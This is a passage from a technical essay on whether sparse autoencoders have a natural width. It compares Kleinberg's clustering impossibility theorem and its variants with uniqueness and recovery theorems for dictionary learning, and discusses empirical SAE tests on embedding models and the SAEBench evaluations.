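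Suppose twenty points all lie at distance 1 from one another, and one more point lies at distance 2 from each of them, which is possible in a space with enough dimensions. K-means with k = 2 puts the distant point in a cluster by itself, with an error of 9.5. Now suppose the twenty points move into two tight clumps of ten, 1 apart. Consistency requires the same partition, which now has an error of about 5. But grouping the distant point with one of the clumps gives an error of about 3.6, so k-means chooses that partition instead.

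Consistency seems to be a property that some good clustering methods have and others lack. If it were part of the definition of clustering, k-means would not be a clustering method. Ackerman and Ben-David view all three conditions this way, since each one excludes some natural method.

*How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy* (2022) criticizes richness as well, arguing that it creates a problem for learning in general. A biologist who has measured a thousand animals doesn't need a method that might sort them into 900 species, and ruling out such answers beforehand may help her find the right one.

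### Supplying k

Zadeh and Ben-David proposed in 2009 that the user should supply the number of clusters, k. Richness then has to cover only partitions into exactly k clusters. None of these refines another, so the three conditions no longer conflict, and single linkage stopped at k clusters meets them all.

This is a good account of what most clustering software does, and it shows that the theorem doesn't make clustering itself impossible, but the user still has to choose k.

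### Scoring partitions instead of choosing one

Ackerman and Ben-David leave k unfixed and apply the conditions to a quality measure, which scores every partition, rather than to a function that returns one partition. Consistency now requires only that shrinking distances within a partition's clusters and stretching those between them never worsens that partition's score. Other partitions may improve more, so the best-scoring partition can have six clusters before such a change and three after it.

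They prove that the three conditions are then compatible. They add a fourth condition, that the score must not depend on the identities of the points, because the other three would allow a measure that favours any partition keeping two particular points together.

Several measures meet all four conditions, including two that they propose, the weakest link and the relative margin. The weakest link of a partition is the longest hop needed to travel between points of the same cluster without leaving it, divided by the shortest distance between clusters. To compute the relative margin, we choose one representative point from each cluster, divide every other point's distance to the nearest representative by its distance to the second nearest, and average these ratios. The relative margin is the smallest average that any choice of representatives gives. Lower values are better for both measures.

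| Numbers | Measure | Four clusters | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 4, 5, 20, 21, 24, 25 | Weakest link | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| | Relative margin | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0, 1, 5, 6, 18, 19, 23, 24 | Weakest link | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| | Relative margin | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The measures agree that two clusters are better than four for the first set of numbers, but they disagree about the second. So the conditions are compatible, but they don't determine which partition is best. For the levels of a single-linkage tree, the weakest link is the distance at which a level starts divided by the distance at which it ends. An analyst who adopts it therefore chooses to measure how long a level lasts by ratios rather than differences, and the data don't determine that choice.

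Ackerman and Ben-David also point out that the k-means error fails richness, because whenever a partition can be refined, some finer partition has a lower error. This remains true after we divide the error by that of putting all the points in one cluster.

### Returning the whole tree

Kleinberg's function must return one partition, but a dendrogram contains a partition and its refinements. In *Persistent Clustering and a Theorem of J. Kleinberg* (2008), Carlsson and Mémoli argue that a clustering method should return such a structure because data can have clusters at several scales. In their 2010 paper on hierarchical clustering, they prove that single linkage is the only method of this kind that meets their conditions.

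As before, u(x, y) is the distance at which x and y first share a cluster. The conditions are:

- Two points on their own, at distance δ, merge at δ.
- If we map one data set into another and no distance grows, then no merging distance grows either. The map may send several points to one, and the second data set may contain extra points.
- No two points merge at a distance below the smallest distance in the data.

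We can see why these conditions determine the tree by working out u(0, 5) for the eight numbers. On their own, 1 and 4 merge at distance 3. Adding the other six numbers can't delay this, so 1 and 4 also merge by distance 3 in the full set. In the same way, 0 merges with 1 and 4 merges with 5 by distance 1. All four therefore share a cluster by distance 3, so u(0, 5) is at most 3.

Next, we map each pair to a single point and place the four resulting points 3 apart. No distance grows, because numbers from different pairs were already at least 3 apart. None of the four points can merge before distance 3, so 0 and 5 can't have merged earlier either, and u(0, 5) is exactly 3. The same two steps give the single-linkage distance for any two points in any data set.

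*Classifying Clustering Schemes* (2010) explains that complete and average linkage both fail the condition on maps. In the earlier example with points 0, 2, 5 and 9, complete linkage doesn't merge 2 and 5 until distance 9, although it merges them at distance 3 when they are the only points.

The result singles out single linkage, a method that many practitioners avoid. According to *Cotorsion torsion triples and the representation theory of filtered hierarchical clustering* (2019), single linkage may fail to detect two dense regions when a sparse region connects them. A row of closely spaced points between two large groups is enough to make them merge early. Carlsson and Mémoli acknowledge that practitioners usually choose complete or average linkage, even though these methods have worse theoretical properties.

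Uniqueness also depends on how much the conditions require. Infinitely many methods satisfy the conditions of Kuroda and colleagues, for instance. A user who needs one partition still has to choose where to cut the tree. Carlsson and Mémoli intend this, and say that how long a level must last to count as significant depends on the problem.

### Weakening consistency

Under a weaker condition, refinement-consistency, a change that favours the current clusters may cause them to split but never to merge. Suppose single linkage merges only across distances up to four times the smallest distance in the data. On the eight numbers the threshold is 4, which gives two groups of four. Moving 0 to 0.5 and the four larger numbers half a unit to the right increases no distance within a group and decreases none between the groups. But it reduces the smallest distance to 0.5 and therefore the threshold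 to 2, so the groups split into pairs.

This rule is scale-invariant and can return every partition except the one with all points separate, because the two closest points always merge. *How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy* describes this combination as possible. The rule can return both a partition and a refinement of it, but a small change in one distance may make the whole partition coarser or finer. The multiplier of four is also a choice, and a multiplier of two would have given the four pairs for the original numbers.

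Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn, in *Clustering Redemption* (2018), blame the conflict on changes in the natural number of clusters. They add a cost function, such as the k-means error, and define the right k as the one between 2 and n − 1 that maximises

$$\frac{\mathrm{OPT}_{k-1}}{\mathrm{OPT}_k},$$

where $\mathrm{OPT}_k$ is the lowest cost with k clusters. Consistency then applies only if this k stays the same. They prove that single linkage, with a suitable cost, meets the new condition along with scale-invariance and with richness for all but the trivial partitions.

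K-means doesn't always meet the new condition, but it does when the clusters are well separated and similar in size. Every point must be more than 5.3 times as far from any other centre as from its own, and no cluster may have more than 1.5 times as many points as another. The case with twenty points and one distant point doesn't meet the size requirement.

This is a better account of what people expect from k-means than Kleinberg's condition, but it relies on an elbow rule to determine the right k. If points are spread evenly over an interval, the k-means error is proportional to 1/k², so the ratio is (k/(k − 1))². This is largest at k = 2, so the rule gives two clusters for data that have none. As in the eight-number example, taking logarithms of the error can also move an elbow from two to four.

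### Testing each condition on dictionaries

The theorem doesn't apply to SAEs as stated, because the researcher supplies the width along with the vectors, and an SAE's latents can overlap, unlike the clusters of a partition. Training an SAE is closer to clustering with a user-supplied k, which avoids the theorem. An impossibility result could matter only for a procedure that also chooses the width.

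The theorem covers the special case of a dictionary with one active latent of weight 1 for each point, because such a dictionary partitions the points. Kleinberg notes that essentially the same proof works for points in Euclidean space. So no procedure can choose the width of such a dictionary from the distances alone and meet all three conditions. For other dictionaries, we have to ask what each condition would mean.

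Scale-invariance carries over easily to dictionaries, where it means that multiplying all activation vectors by the same number should not change the dictionary's directions. A TopK SAE with fixed width and sparsity level satisfies this in the ideal case, because the best reconstructions grow by the same factor. An SAE with a fixed penalty λ does not, because Dorrell's stopping rule for ideal dictionaries compares the length of the remaining error with λ, which makes λ a fixed distance. The ideal dictionary for his cross-shaped data needed four latents, but it needs none if we shrink the cross until every point lies within λ of the offset.

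A researcher could avoid this by first dividing all the vectors by their average length. But the penalty would then behave like the relative stopping rule. Adding some very long vectors to the data would shrink all the others, and some latents might no longer be worth their penalty.

Richness would require every dictionary to be the answer for some data. Fixing the width rules out dictionaries of other widths, just as fixing k rules out partitions with other numbers of clusters. The sparsity penalty rules out more dictionaries. By Dorrell's theorem, no ideal dictionary contains both a latent for dogs and a separate latent for labradors that is active only when the dog latent is. This differs from Kleinberg's ban on returning both a partition and its refinement, because it concerns two latents in the same dictionary, while Kleinberg's result concerns answers for different data.

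Consistency is the hardest axiom to translate. It requires us to know which pairs of points belong together, but a blue square and a blue circle share one latent and differ in another. We could require that objects sharing at least one latent don't move apart, and that objects sharing none don't move closer.

For the coloured shapes, however, this version is almost trivial. Let A be the distance between two colours and B the distance between two shapes, with the colour and shape directions at right angles. Objects that differ only in colour are A apart, those that differ only in shape are B apart, and those that differ in both are √(A² + B²) apart. The condition applies only to changes in which A and B don't grow and √(A² + B²) doesn't shrink, so neither A nor B can change. The condition therefore never tests whether the dictionary stays the same when distances change, as long as the objects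 remain sums of a colour and a shape.

### Angles and a counterexample

Activation vectors have directions from the offset as well as distances from one another, and the angles between those directions don't change when we multiply all the vectors by the same number. A width-choosing procedure can use these angles. For example, it could apply single linkage to them, merge only across angles of up to 10 degrees, and give each resulting group one latent with a free weight.

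This procedure is scale-invariant, although it has a fixed threshold. It is rich if there are enough dimensions, because we can get any grouping by pointing all vectors in a group in the same direction and placing different groups at right angles. It is also consistent if we apply Kleinberg's condition to angles instead of distances. Shrinking the angles within groups and widening those between them keeps linked vectors less than 10 degrees apart and vectors in different groups more than 10 degrees apart.

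So with these versions of the conditions, the corresponding impossibility claim is false, at least for dictionaries with one active latent. The reason for requiring scale-invariance was that units are a matter of convention. The angle between two activation vectors doesn't depend on units, so a fixed angle isn't arbitrary in the way a fixed distance is.

Extensions of Kleinberg's theorem also concern groups of points. *Possibility results for graph clustering* (2018) proves a version for connected graphs in which only some pairs of points have a distance, after weakening richness to suit graphs. *Functorial Hierarchical Clustering with Overlaps* (2016) extends Carlsson and Mémoli's approach to clusters that can overlap. This is closer to an SAE, whose latents also overlap, but each cluster is still a set of points with no direction or weight, and nobody adds clusters together to reconstruct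 a point. A counterpart for dictionaries would need its own conditions and proof.

### The preference in the rule

The angle procedure meets all the conditions, but it doesn't remove the choice of granularity. If two groups of vectors point 15 degrees apart, the procedure gives them two latents, but with a threshold of 20 degrees it would give them one. The vectors alone don't determine which threshold is right.

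A rule that chooses granularity from the data alone has to build in some preference about how fine the result should be. For partitions, the rule can fix a number of clusters or a distance, or it can compare distances with one another using a fraction such as 10% or a multiplier such as four. For dictionaries, the preference may be a value of λ, a tolerated error or a code for the message. Kleinberg didn't prove that dictionaries need such a preference, and this claim is much weaker than the claim that no true width exists.

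A preference can also be correct. If the engineer's machine has a tolerance of two millimetres, a fixed distance of two millimetres gives the right clusters. Someone who believes in true features could likewise build in an assumption about how networks represent things. Kleinberg's 2026 theorem with Peng and Garg derives a unique dictionary from such an assumption.

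## The case for one true dictionary

Kleinberg's 2002 theorem assumes nothing about where the data come from, but people who believe in true features assume that each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list. If they are right, and the sums vary enough, only one list can account for the data.

### Planes that share a line

Suppose the colours and shapes in our earlier example vary in strength independently, so that one blue square is 0.3 of "blue" plus 0.9 of "square" and another is 0.8 of "blue" plus 0.2 of "square". The blue squares then spread out over the plane that contains both directions. Each of the nine combinations has its own plane. The plane of the blue squares meets the plane of the blue circles in a single line, the direction for "blue".

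If there are enough objects of each kind, the six true directions are the only dictionary of six latents, two active at a time, that can reconstruct all these objects exactly. With enough blue squares, some pair of latents has to reconstruct two that aren't on the same line through the origin, so both latents must lie in the plane of the blue squares. The same is true of the other planes, so the dictionary has to fill 18 places, two in each of the nine planes. A true direction fills three places, because each colour occurs with three shapes and each shape with three colours. Any other direction lies in at most one plane, so six latents can fill all 18 places only if they are the six true directions.

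A partition of the same objects into nine clusters gives us no such evidence, because clusters don't intersect.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved a general uniqueness theorem like the one Song and colleagues rely on. It requires only the true dictionary, not its rival, to give different vectors for different combinations of at most ℓ directions. For six directions and ℓ = 2, three randomly weighted examples of each of the 15 pairs, 45 in all, are enough for uniqueness.

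However, the number of examples needed grows very quickly. With 4,096 directions, 32 of them active at a time, the same result requires 33 examples of every possible set of 32, and there are about 10^80 such sets.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, showed that most of these sets needn't occur. It is enough for each feature to occur in the same number of sets, and for the sets containing a feature to have only that feature in common. The coloured shapes meet this condition, since the three kinds of blue object share only their colour. For them the theorem requires nine of the 15 pairs, with 16 objects of each kind. The required number of examples of each kind still grows very fast with ℓ, although simulations on small cases succeeded with a small fraction of that number.

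Their theorem also covers dictionaries that are somewhat too wide. For the coloured shapes, it guarantees that seven latents include at least four of the six true directions, and that eight include at least two. Counting places gives a stronger guarantee in this example, since seven latents must include all six and eight must include at least five. The width needs some upper limit, because otherwise each data vector could have its own latent.

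The theorem also allows for noise, but only a little. Suppose two features at right angles each occur alone with strength 1. A single latent halfway between them reconstructs each with an error of length 0.71. Anyone who tolerates an error that large can't tell from the data whether there are two features or one.

### Letting the width and the sparsity level vary

These theorems compare the true dictionary with others that have the same sparsity level and a similar width. Peng and colleagues ask whether a dictionary with a different width and a different sparsity level could do as well. Stated precisely, their postulate is that a network has M features and that each activation vector uses at most S of them, with positive weights. They also require the directions to be distinct enough for the weights to be recoverable. If A is the matrix of directions and v any list of weights with at most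 2S nonzero entries, then

$$\lVert Av\rVert \ge \gamma\,\lVert v\rVert$$

for some fixed γ above zero.

Now consider a rival dictionary with m latents, at most ℓ of them active at a time. It must satisfy the same inequality, with ℓ in place of S. Peng and colleagues call it efficient if it meets any one of three conditions:

- m = M and ℓ = S
- ℓ < S, whatever the width
- m < M and ℓ < 2S

If the network has 1,000 features and uses at most ten at a time, a dictionary of 5,000 latents with nine active and one of 900 latents with 19 active are both efficient. A dictionary of 900 latents with 20 active and one of 2,000 latents with ten active are both inefficient.

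By their first theorem, the true dictionary is the only efficient one that reconstructs every input exactly, provided the features are rich. Features are rich when every set of S features occurs together, with strengths so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces can contain them all.

In the proof, the strengths vary so much that the space spanned by any S features must lie inside the space spanned by some ℓ latents, so ℓ can't be smaller than S. If ℓ equals S and the widths are equal, the spaces coincide, and their intersections identify the single directions, as they did for "blue".

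The hard case is a narrower dictionary with ℓ below 2S. We connect each true feature to the latents that reconstruct it. If there are fewer latents than features, some group of features is connected to fewer latents than it has members. The smallest such group has more than 2S features, because any 2S features have independent directions and so need at least 2S latents.

Peng and colleagues show that the features in this group form a tree in which neighbours share a latent and each link uses a different latent. A piece of this tree with 2S links has 2S + 1 features, which we can colour black and white so that every link joins a black feature to a white one. The less common colour has at most S features, yet these features use all 2S latents. But any S features can occur together, so between them they can use at most ℓ latents, which is fewer than 2S. This contradiction shows that no such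 dictionary exists.

They also prove that saving width is usually far more expensive than a doubling. For almost every choice of M directions in d dimensions, an exact dictionary with m latents, where m is more than d, needs at least

$$1+(d-1)\,\frac{M-m}{M}$$

active latents. In 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary 10% narrower than the true one would need at least 309. (The researchers used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems, and have published formal versions that a computer can verify.)

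### Why the composites escape the theorem

When colours and shapes have fixed strength, nine composites such as "blue square" reconstruct every object exactly with one active latent. These composites are efficient by the second condition but aren't the six true features. The theorem doesn't apply because the data aren't rich. No object has two colours, and the strengths never vary.

The counting argument fails here because the strengths are fixed. If any two of the six features could occur together but always at strength 1, there would be 15 kinds of object, and 15 composites could reconstruct them with one active latent each. If the strengths vary, the argument gives the six true features even when no object has two colours.

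This matters because no network could have every combination. For example, a word can't begin with both "a" and "b". Even the requirement on strengths is an idealisation, since any finite collection of vectors lies on finitely many lines. Garfinkle and Hillar's weaker condition gives some reason to think that uniqueness holds with far less variety. But I worry more about features that are either present or absent, because composites can replace them without any loss of accuracy.

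### A prefix of the list

Real SAEs are probably narrower than the true dictionary, and they reconstruct only approximately. For these SAEs, Peng and colleagues prove their recovery principle. A narrow dictionary recovers the most common true features, and a wider one also recovers the next most common.

When a prefix grows, it keeps its old features and adds new ones. In contrast, when we went from two clusters to four on the numbers 0, 1, 4, 5, 20, 21, 24 and 25, we split both of the original groups. So a narrow dictionary would be missing some of the right units, while a coarse partition covers all the data with broader ones.

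The theorem assumes that exactly S features are active on every input, that the SAE has this same sparsity level, and that its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Each feature must sometimes occur without any other given feature, and the strengths must vary. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which the i-th most common feature is active. The frequencies of the features that don't fit in the dictionary add up to

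$$T(m)=\sum_{j>m}p_j .$$

The dictionary then recovers feature i whenever $p_i \ge C\,T(m)$, where the constant C doesn't depend on m or M. To recover a feature, a latent must point in nearly the same direction and be active on nearly the same inputs.

This is again because spaces intersect. If the dictionary accurately reconstructs most inputs that contain a given set of features, some set of its latents must span nearly the same space as those features. Comparing the spaces for sets that share only one feature isolates that feature. This works for a common feature if the features the dictionary omits are rare enough not to spoil the reconstructions.

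The guarantee is weak. If frequency falls with rank to the power −1.5, the number of features it covers grows as the cube root of the width, so making a dictionary a thousand times wider guarantees only ten times as many features. If frequency falls more slowly than one over the rank, the theorem guarantees nothing until the dictionary has room for nearly every feature. The frequencies of the latents fell that slowly over the ranks that Michaud and colleagues examined in two Gemma Scope SAEs.

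The constant C in the published proof is also enormous, exceeding 10^3,000 when 32 features are active at a time. Even a feature present in every input would not qualify unless the omitted features were practically nonexistent. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't tight, and SAEs trained on their simulated data recovered a much larger share of the features than it guarantees. So the theorem gives a reason to expect a prefix, but it doesn't predict how long that prefix will be in any real SAE.

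### Parents that return

The recovery principle does not cover hierarchies, because a "labrador" feature never occurs without "dog". Peng and colleagues have a separate theorem for families of one parent and two children, in which exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. If a family is common enough, the dictionary contains one latent that is active on nearly the same inputs as the parent, and one latent for each child.

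The theorem doesn't determine the children's directions. Suppose an input contains the "dog" direction a with strength y and the "labrador" direction b with strength z. For any positive t,

$$y\,a+z\,b=(y+tz)\,a+z\,(b-ta).$$

The right-hand side uses another direction for labradors, but its two latents are active on the same inputs as before. So we can tell which inputs mention labradors without finding a unique "labrador" direction.

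This seems to contradict Dorrell's proof that the best dictionary never contains a latent that is active only when another one is, but the two theorems concern different losses. In Dorrell's, every unit of weight adds to the penalty, so merging "dog" and "labrador" into one direction reduces it. Peng and colleagues limit the number of active latents but don't penalize their use, so merging has no advantage as long as the limit is high enough. Whether an ideal wide dictionary has latents for both dogs and labradors therefore depends partly on how the researcher enforces sparsity.

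They use the same idea to explain feature splitting. Suppose a network has features for pets, dogs and cats, and the SAE has only one latent for all three. That latent will point mostly along "pet". With two latents, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent is active on pets in general. With three, each feature can have its own latent. A general latent should therefore disappear as the dictionary widens and later come back.

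### Tests at nine widths

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, networks that turn a whole text into a single vector. The models were Google's Gemini Embedding 2, with 3,072 dimensions, and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, with 4,096. They embedded about 90 million texts and trained TopK SAEs at nine widths from 512 to 131,072. The number of active latents rose with the width, from 32 to 128.

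They called a latent persistent if it had a match in every wider SAE. Two latents could match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and each latent could have only one partner in a comparison. The table gives their results at three widths. The last two columns are controls on the Gemini model. The first shows how many latents persist when the narrower SAE has 128 active latents, and the second shows how many have a match in an SAE of the same width trained with a new seed.

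| Width | Wider SAEs to match | Gemini | Nemotron | Gemini, 128 active | Gemini, new seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 43.2% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 58.7% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 54.5% |

About 73% of the Gemini latents at width 4,096 had a match in all five wider SAEs, compared with 87% that had a match when the researchers changed only the seed. This is hard to explain if widening a dictionary only divides its latents into finer ones. The result at width 32,768 is less impressive, because fewer than half of those latents had the necessary matches, even though only two were required.

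A threshold of 0.7 lets some composites through. The latent for "blue square" is just similar enough to both "blue" and "square" to pass, so it could match one of them at one width and the other at the next, and count as persistent even though it is neither. Peng and colleagues repeated the test with thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8. They also compared when latents were active, which is a more informative check. If all nine objects are equally common, the activity of "blue square" correlates at only 0.5 with that of "blue", so it would fail a threshold of 0.7. On this activity test, 59.7% of Gemini latents and 66.4% of Nemotron latents at width 4,096 were persistent.

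As the theory predicts, common latents were more likely to persist. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. But common patterns also give an SAE more examples to learn from, so common latents might be more likely to persist even if there were no true features.

The researchers compared the SAEs with k-means on the same vectors. As the number of clusters rose from 512 to 131,072, the clusters became smaller, whereas wider SAEs kept a similar number of common latents and added many rare ones. It looks as if wider SAEs learn a longer prefix of the same list of latents. The researchers point out that the difference from k-means is partly arithmetic, because each vector belongs to only one cluster but can activate several latents.

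### Different data and different networks

If true features exist, SAEs trained on different texts should agree about the features that are common in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text and compared them in pairs. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched, depending on the pair. As a baseline they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of the PCA directions matched, and only 1% did for the typical pair.

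Eight of the ten pairs of collections shared at least one data set, and one collection contained all the others. The PCA baseline had the same advantage, so shared data can't be the whole explanation. But PCA is a weak baseline, because its components must be at right angles and can change a great deal when two of them explain similar amounts of variance. SAEs trained on artificial vectors with the same overall spread but no true features would make a better comparison.

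In the widest SAEs of the two models, about 11,000 of the 131,072 latents had a partner in the other model whose activity correlated at 0.7 or more, including latents for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. Two separately built networks are very unlikely to share these latents by chance. But both were trained on human writing, so the matches may reflect topics that are distinct in the texts. The matches also cover only about 8% of the latents.

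These tests are limited because the theory predicts "many" matches without specifying a number, so results of 26% and 59% both fit it.

### The letter "a" and the sparsity level

To look for parents and children, Peng and colleagues used known hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. For each category, they picked the latent that best detected it in one half of the data, then measured that latent's F1 score on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest at one of the two largest widths. No SAE could reliably detect a city's continent until the researchers embedded the question "what continent is [city] in" instead of the city's name alone.

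The latent for words beginning with "a" in the Gemini model is the clearest case of a parent that disappears and returns. The table shows, for each two-letter beginning, the share of words on which the latent was active.

| Width | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, most of those words activated separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" instead. At width 131,072, the SAE had both these latents and a general one.

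The theory predicts this, but the sparsity level had also risen from 32 to 128. When the researchers gave the narrower SAEs the same sparsity level as the widest ones, the effect disappeared. They conclude that feature splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. This supports the idea that general and specific features coexist, but it also means that the parent's return is not evidence about width.

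*Sparse but Wrong: Incorrect L0 Leads to Incorrect Features* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that an SAE learns the wrong features if L0, the number of latents active at once, is set incorrectly. Suppose the data are coloured shapes, with the strengths of colour and shape varying uniformly and independently between 0 and 1. If only one latent can be active, the six true directions leave an average squared error of 0.167, because the reconstruction omits the weaker part of each object. Nine composites leave only 0.083, so an SAE with room for them would do better to learn them. If two latents can be active, the true directions reconstruct every object exactly, while the nine composites still leave some error. If all six can be active and weights may be negative, any six independent directions reconstruct everything, so the data no longer determine the dictionary.

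The sparsity level has a large effect in practice too. At width 4,096 on the Gemini model, only 72% of the latents had a match when the researchers raised the level from 32 to 128, compared with 87% when they changed the seed.

Peng and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet also allowed too few active latents. If so, the neighbouring latents those SAEs had for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio would be composites that share a San Francisco feature. In Peng and colleagues' own SAEs, the median similarity between latents for different prefixes beginning with "a" fell from 0.144 at width 32,768 to 0.008 at width 131,072, as we would expect if composites had broken up. The sparsity level doubled between those widths, so we again can't attribute the drop to width alone.

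Leask and colleagues had described the latents of a wide SAE as combinations of latents like those in narrower ones. Peng and colleagues do the reverse and treat the latents of their widest SAE as stand-ins for true features. They describe a latent at width 4,096 that responds to "transform" as a mixture of latents for the word itself, the Transformers films, electrical transformers and a few other things. The example is persuasive, since a question about Autobots activates this latent and the wide SAE's latent for the films, but hardly any of the others. However, by choosing the widest SAE as the standard, they assume that its latents are closer to the truth, which is part of what they want to show.

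Someone who wants the true dictionary must therefore find the true sparsity level as well. According to Peng and colleagues, Chanin and others earlier suggested adjusting the level until the latents' directions are nearly at right angles to each other. This rule is sensible if the true directions are also nearly at right angles, which is one more assumption about how the network represents things. One level is also unlikely to suit every input, since a long text may well contain more features than a short one.

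### How close the fit has to be

The uniqueness theorems require an exact or very close fit, which SAEs on large models don't achieve. According to the formula Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4, an SAE with 16 million latents, 32 of them active, leaves about 30% of the variance unexplained. If each vector were a sum of 32 equally strong features at right angles, that would be equivalent to missing nearly ten of them. With an error that large, two quite different dictionaries could fit equally well.

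The recovery principle allows for error, but it applies only if training comes close to the best dictionary. Plascencia's SAEs never recovered the full dictionary. When he doubled the length of training in the most promising setting, the similarity between a typical true feature and its best latent rose only from 0.727 to 0.729, so too little training probably doesn't explain the failure. His SAEs used a sparsity penalty, while those of Peng and colleagues fixed the number of active latents, which may account for some of the difference in results.

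The evidence also comes from embedding models, an unusual kind of network that developers train to place related texts close together. The final vector has to summarise the whole text in a form that simple comparisons can use, which may favour separate directions for separate topics. By contrast, the vectors inside a language model represent a text token by token, and later layers use them for further computation. Peng and colleagues call these vectors the natural next place to test the theory.

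### The size of the true dictionary

Even if the postulate is exactly right, the theorems don't estimate M, though they suggest a way to find it. At the true sparsity level, no dictionary narrower than the true one can reconstruct all the data, so M is the smallest width that gives an exact fit, and a researcher could find it by widening the dictionary until the error disappeared. But real error curves never reach zero, and rare features may hardly affect them.

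The count of persistent latents doesn't give us the true width either. On the Gemini model it was 303 at width 512, 2,974 at width 4,096 and 15,881 at width 32,768, with no sign of levelling off. A growing prefix of the list should behave this way, and the counts show only that the list, if there is one, is long.

Clustering can have a true number of clusters in the same sense, if the data come from a mixture of Gaussians. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) treats clustering and dictionary learning as one problem, in which hidden concepts produce the data and the question is whether two different sets of concepts could produce the same data. The paper uses this framework to derive known uniqueness results for both dictionary learning and mixtures.

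One of their examples shows why assumptions are unavoidable. Suppose we observe u half the time and v half the time. There may be two equally common concepts, one that always produces u and one that always produces v. Or one concept may occur three-quarters of the time, producing u in two-thirds of those cases and v in the rest, while a second concept always produces v. Both accounts predict the same data, but v always comes from the same concept in the first account and is equally likely to come from either concept in the second. To choose between them, we have to rule out one kind of account in advance, for instance by assuming that each concept always produces the same observation.

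What an SAE fails to reconstruct could likewise be noise or thousands of rare features. Peng and colleagues postulate that there is no noise, but if that is slightly wrong, the best width might grow with the data, as the best number of clusters can when a mixture model is misspecified.

The sparse model has one advantage over a mixture, in that it makes predictions about combinations nobody has seen. Suppose we train a dictionary on eight of the nine kinds of coloured shape, with varying strengths, and leave out the blue squares. If it finds the six true directions, it will also reconstruct blue squares exactly. A mixture fitted to the same eight kinds has no component for blue squares. Researchers could run the same test on a real network, without knowing M, by holding back all texts that combine two particular topics.

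## Choosing a width by tasks, interventions or several levels

Even if networks have a definite list of features, the uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues doesn't give the list's length, and researchers have to set a width before training an SAE. Statisticians are used to working without a known k. Hennig advises them to decide which properties the clusters need for their purpose, then choose a method that tends to produce those properties. K-means, for example, tends to produce round clusters of similar size, which suits only some purposes.

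The same advice applies to the choice of data. A university with data on its students' marks and backgrounds could cluster the students by their science marks, their humanities marks, their backgrounds, or everything together. Some methods select variables automatically, but they can't determine which of these clusterings the university should be interested in.

The analyst can then check how stable the clusters are and how well they serve her purpose. If she wants to predict which students will drop out, she can compare several values of k by how well the resulting clusters predict dropout.

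### Cell types at several resolutions

Biologists often cluster thousands of cells by gene activity to find out which cell types a tissue contains, usually without knowing beforehand how many there are. Zappia and Oshlack (2018), in *Clustering trees*, suggest looking at several values of k together, in a diagram that shows how cells move between clusters as k increases. Unlike in a dendrogram, a cluster can draw its members from several clusters at the previous k, because the algorithm may cluster the cells afresh each time. Researchers can also add outside information to the diagram, such as the activity of a gene that marks a known cell type.

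Suppose a cluster of T cells at k = 5 splits in two at k = 6, with the gene CD4 active in one part and CD8 in the other. Immunologists would recognise these as helper and killer cells. The difference in gene activity is a good reason to think the split is real, but it doesn't make the broader cluster wrong. Someone counting the T cells in a tumour can use k = 5, and someone studying how T cells kill can use k = 6.

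Biologists could instead pick the k that best matches an accepted list of cell types. Hennig warns that such a list may not be the only correct classification. For example, dividing cells of different types have a lot in common. A clustering that separated them from resting cells would score badly against the list, even though it had found a real difference. He adds that matching known classes is informative only if those classes are a good model for the ones the researcher hopes to find in new data.

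Miller and Alexander (2025), in *Moving Past Single Metrics*, applied similar methods to 30,000 political Twitter biographies, clustering them with every k from 1 to 20. For each cluster, they found the largest share of its members that came from a single cluster at the previous k, then averaged these shares. For our eight numbers (0, 1, 4, 5, 20, 21, 24 and 25), the average is 1 when going from two clusters to three, because one group of four splits into pairs and the other stays whole. For points spread evenly over an interval, the average at the same step is 0.83, because half the points in the middle third come from each of the earlier halves.

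The score is therefore some evidence of nested structure, but it doesn't show which level to use. The step from three clusters to four on the eight numbers also scores 1. Miller and Alexander conclude that the analyst has to balance how informative the clusters are against how many of them a reader can take in.

### Task scores at three widths

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares dictionaries in a similar way. It applies eight tests to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000. Its main results are for a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B.

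One test, loss recovered, replaces the network's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how well the network still predicts the next token. If H is the network's prediction loss with the reconstruction, $H_{\text{orig}}$ its normal loss, and $H_0$ its loss when zeros replace the activations, the score is

$$\frac{H-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0}.$$

With a normal loss of 2, a loss of 10 with zeros and a loss of 2.4 with the reconstruction, the SAE scores 0.95.

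Other tests evaluate the latents. In automated interpretability, a language model describes a latent and then predicts from the description which texts activate it. Sparse probing picks the latent that best detects a labelled concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and measures its accuracy. The absorption test builds on the first-letter test of Chanin and colleagues.

The spurious correlation removal test starts with a classifier that has learned to recognise professions partly by gender. The researchers set a few gender-related latents to zero, usually 20, and measure how much better the classifier becomes at recognising professions. A high score means that those latents contain most of the information about gender and little else.

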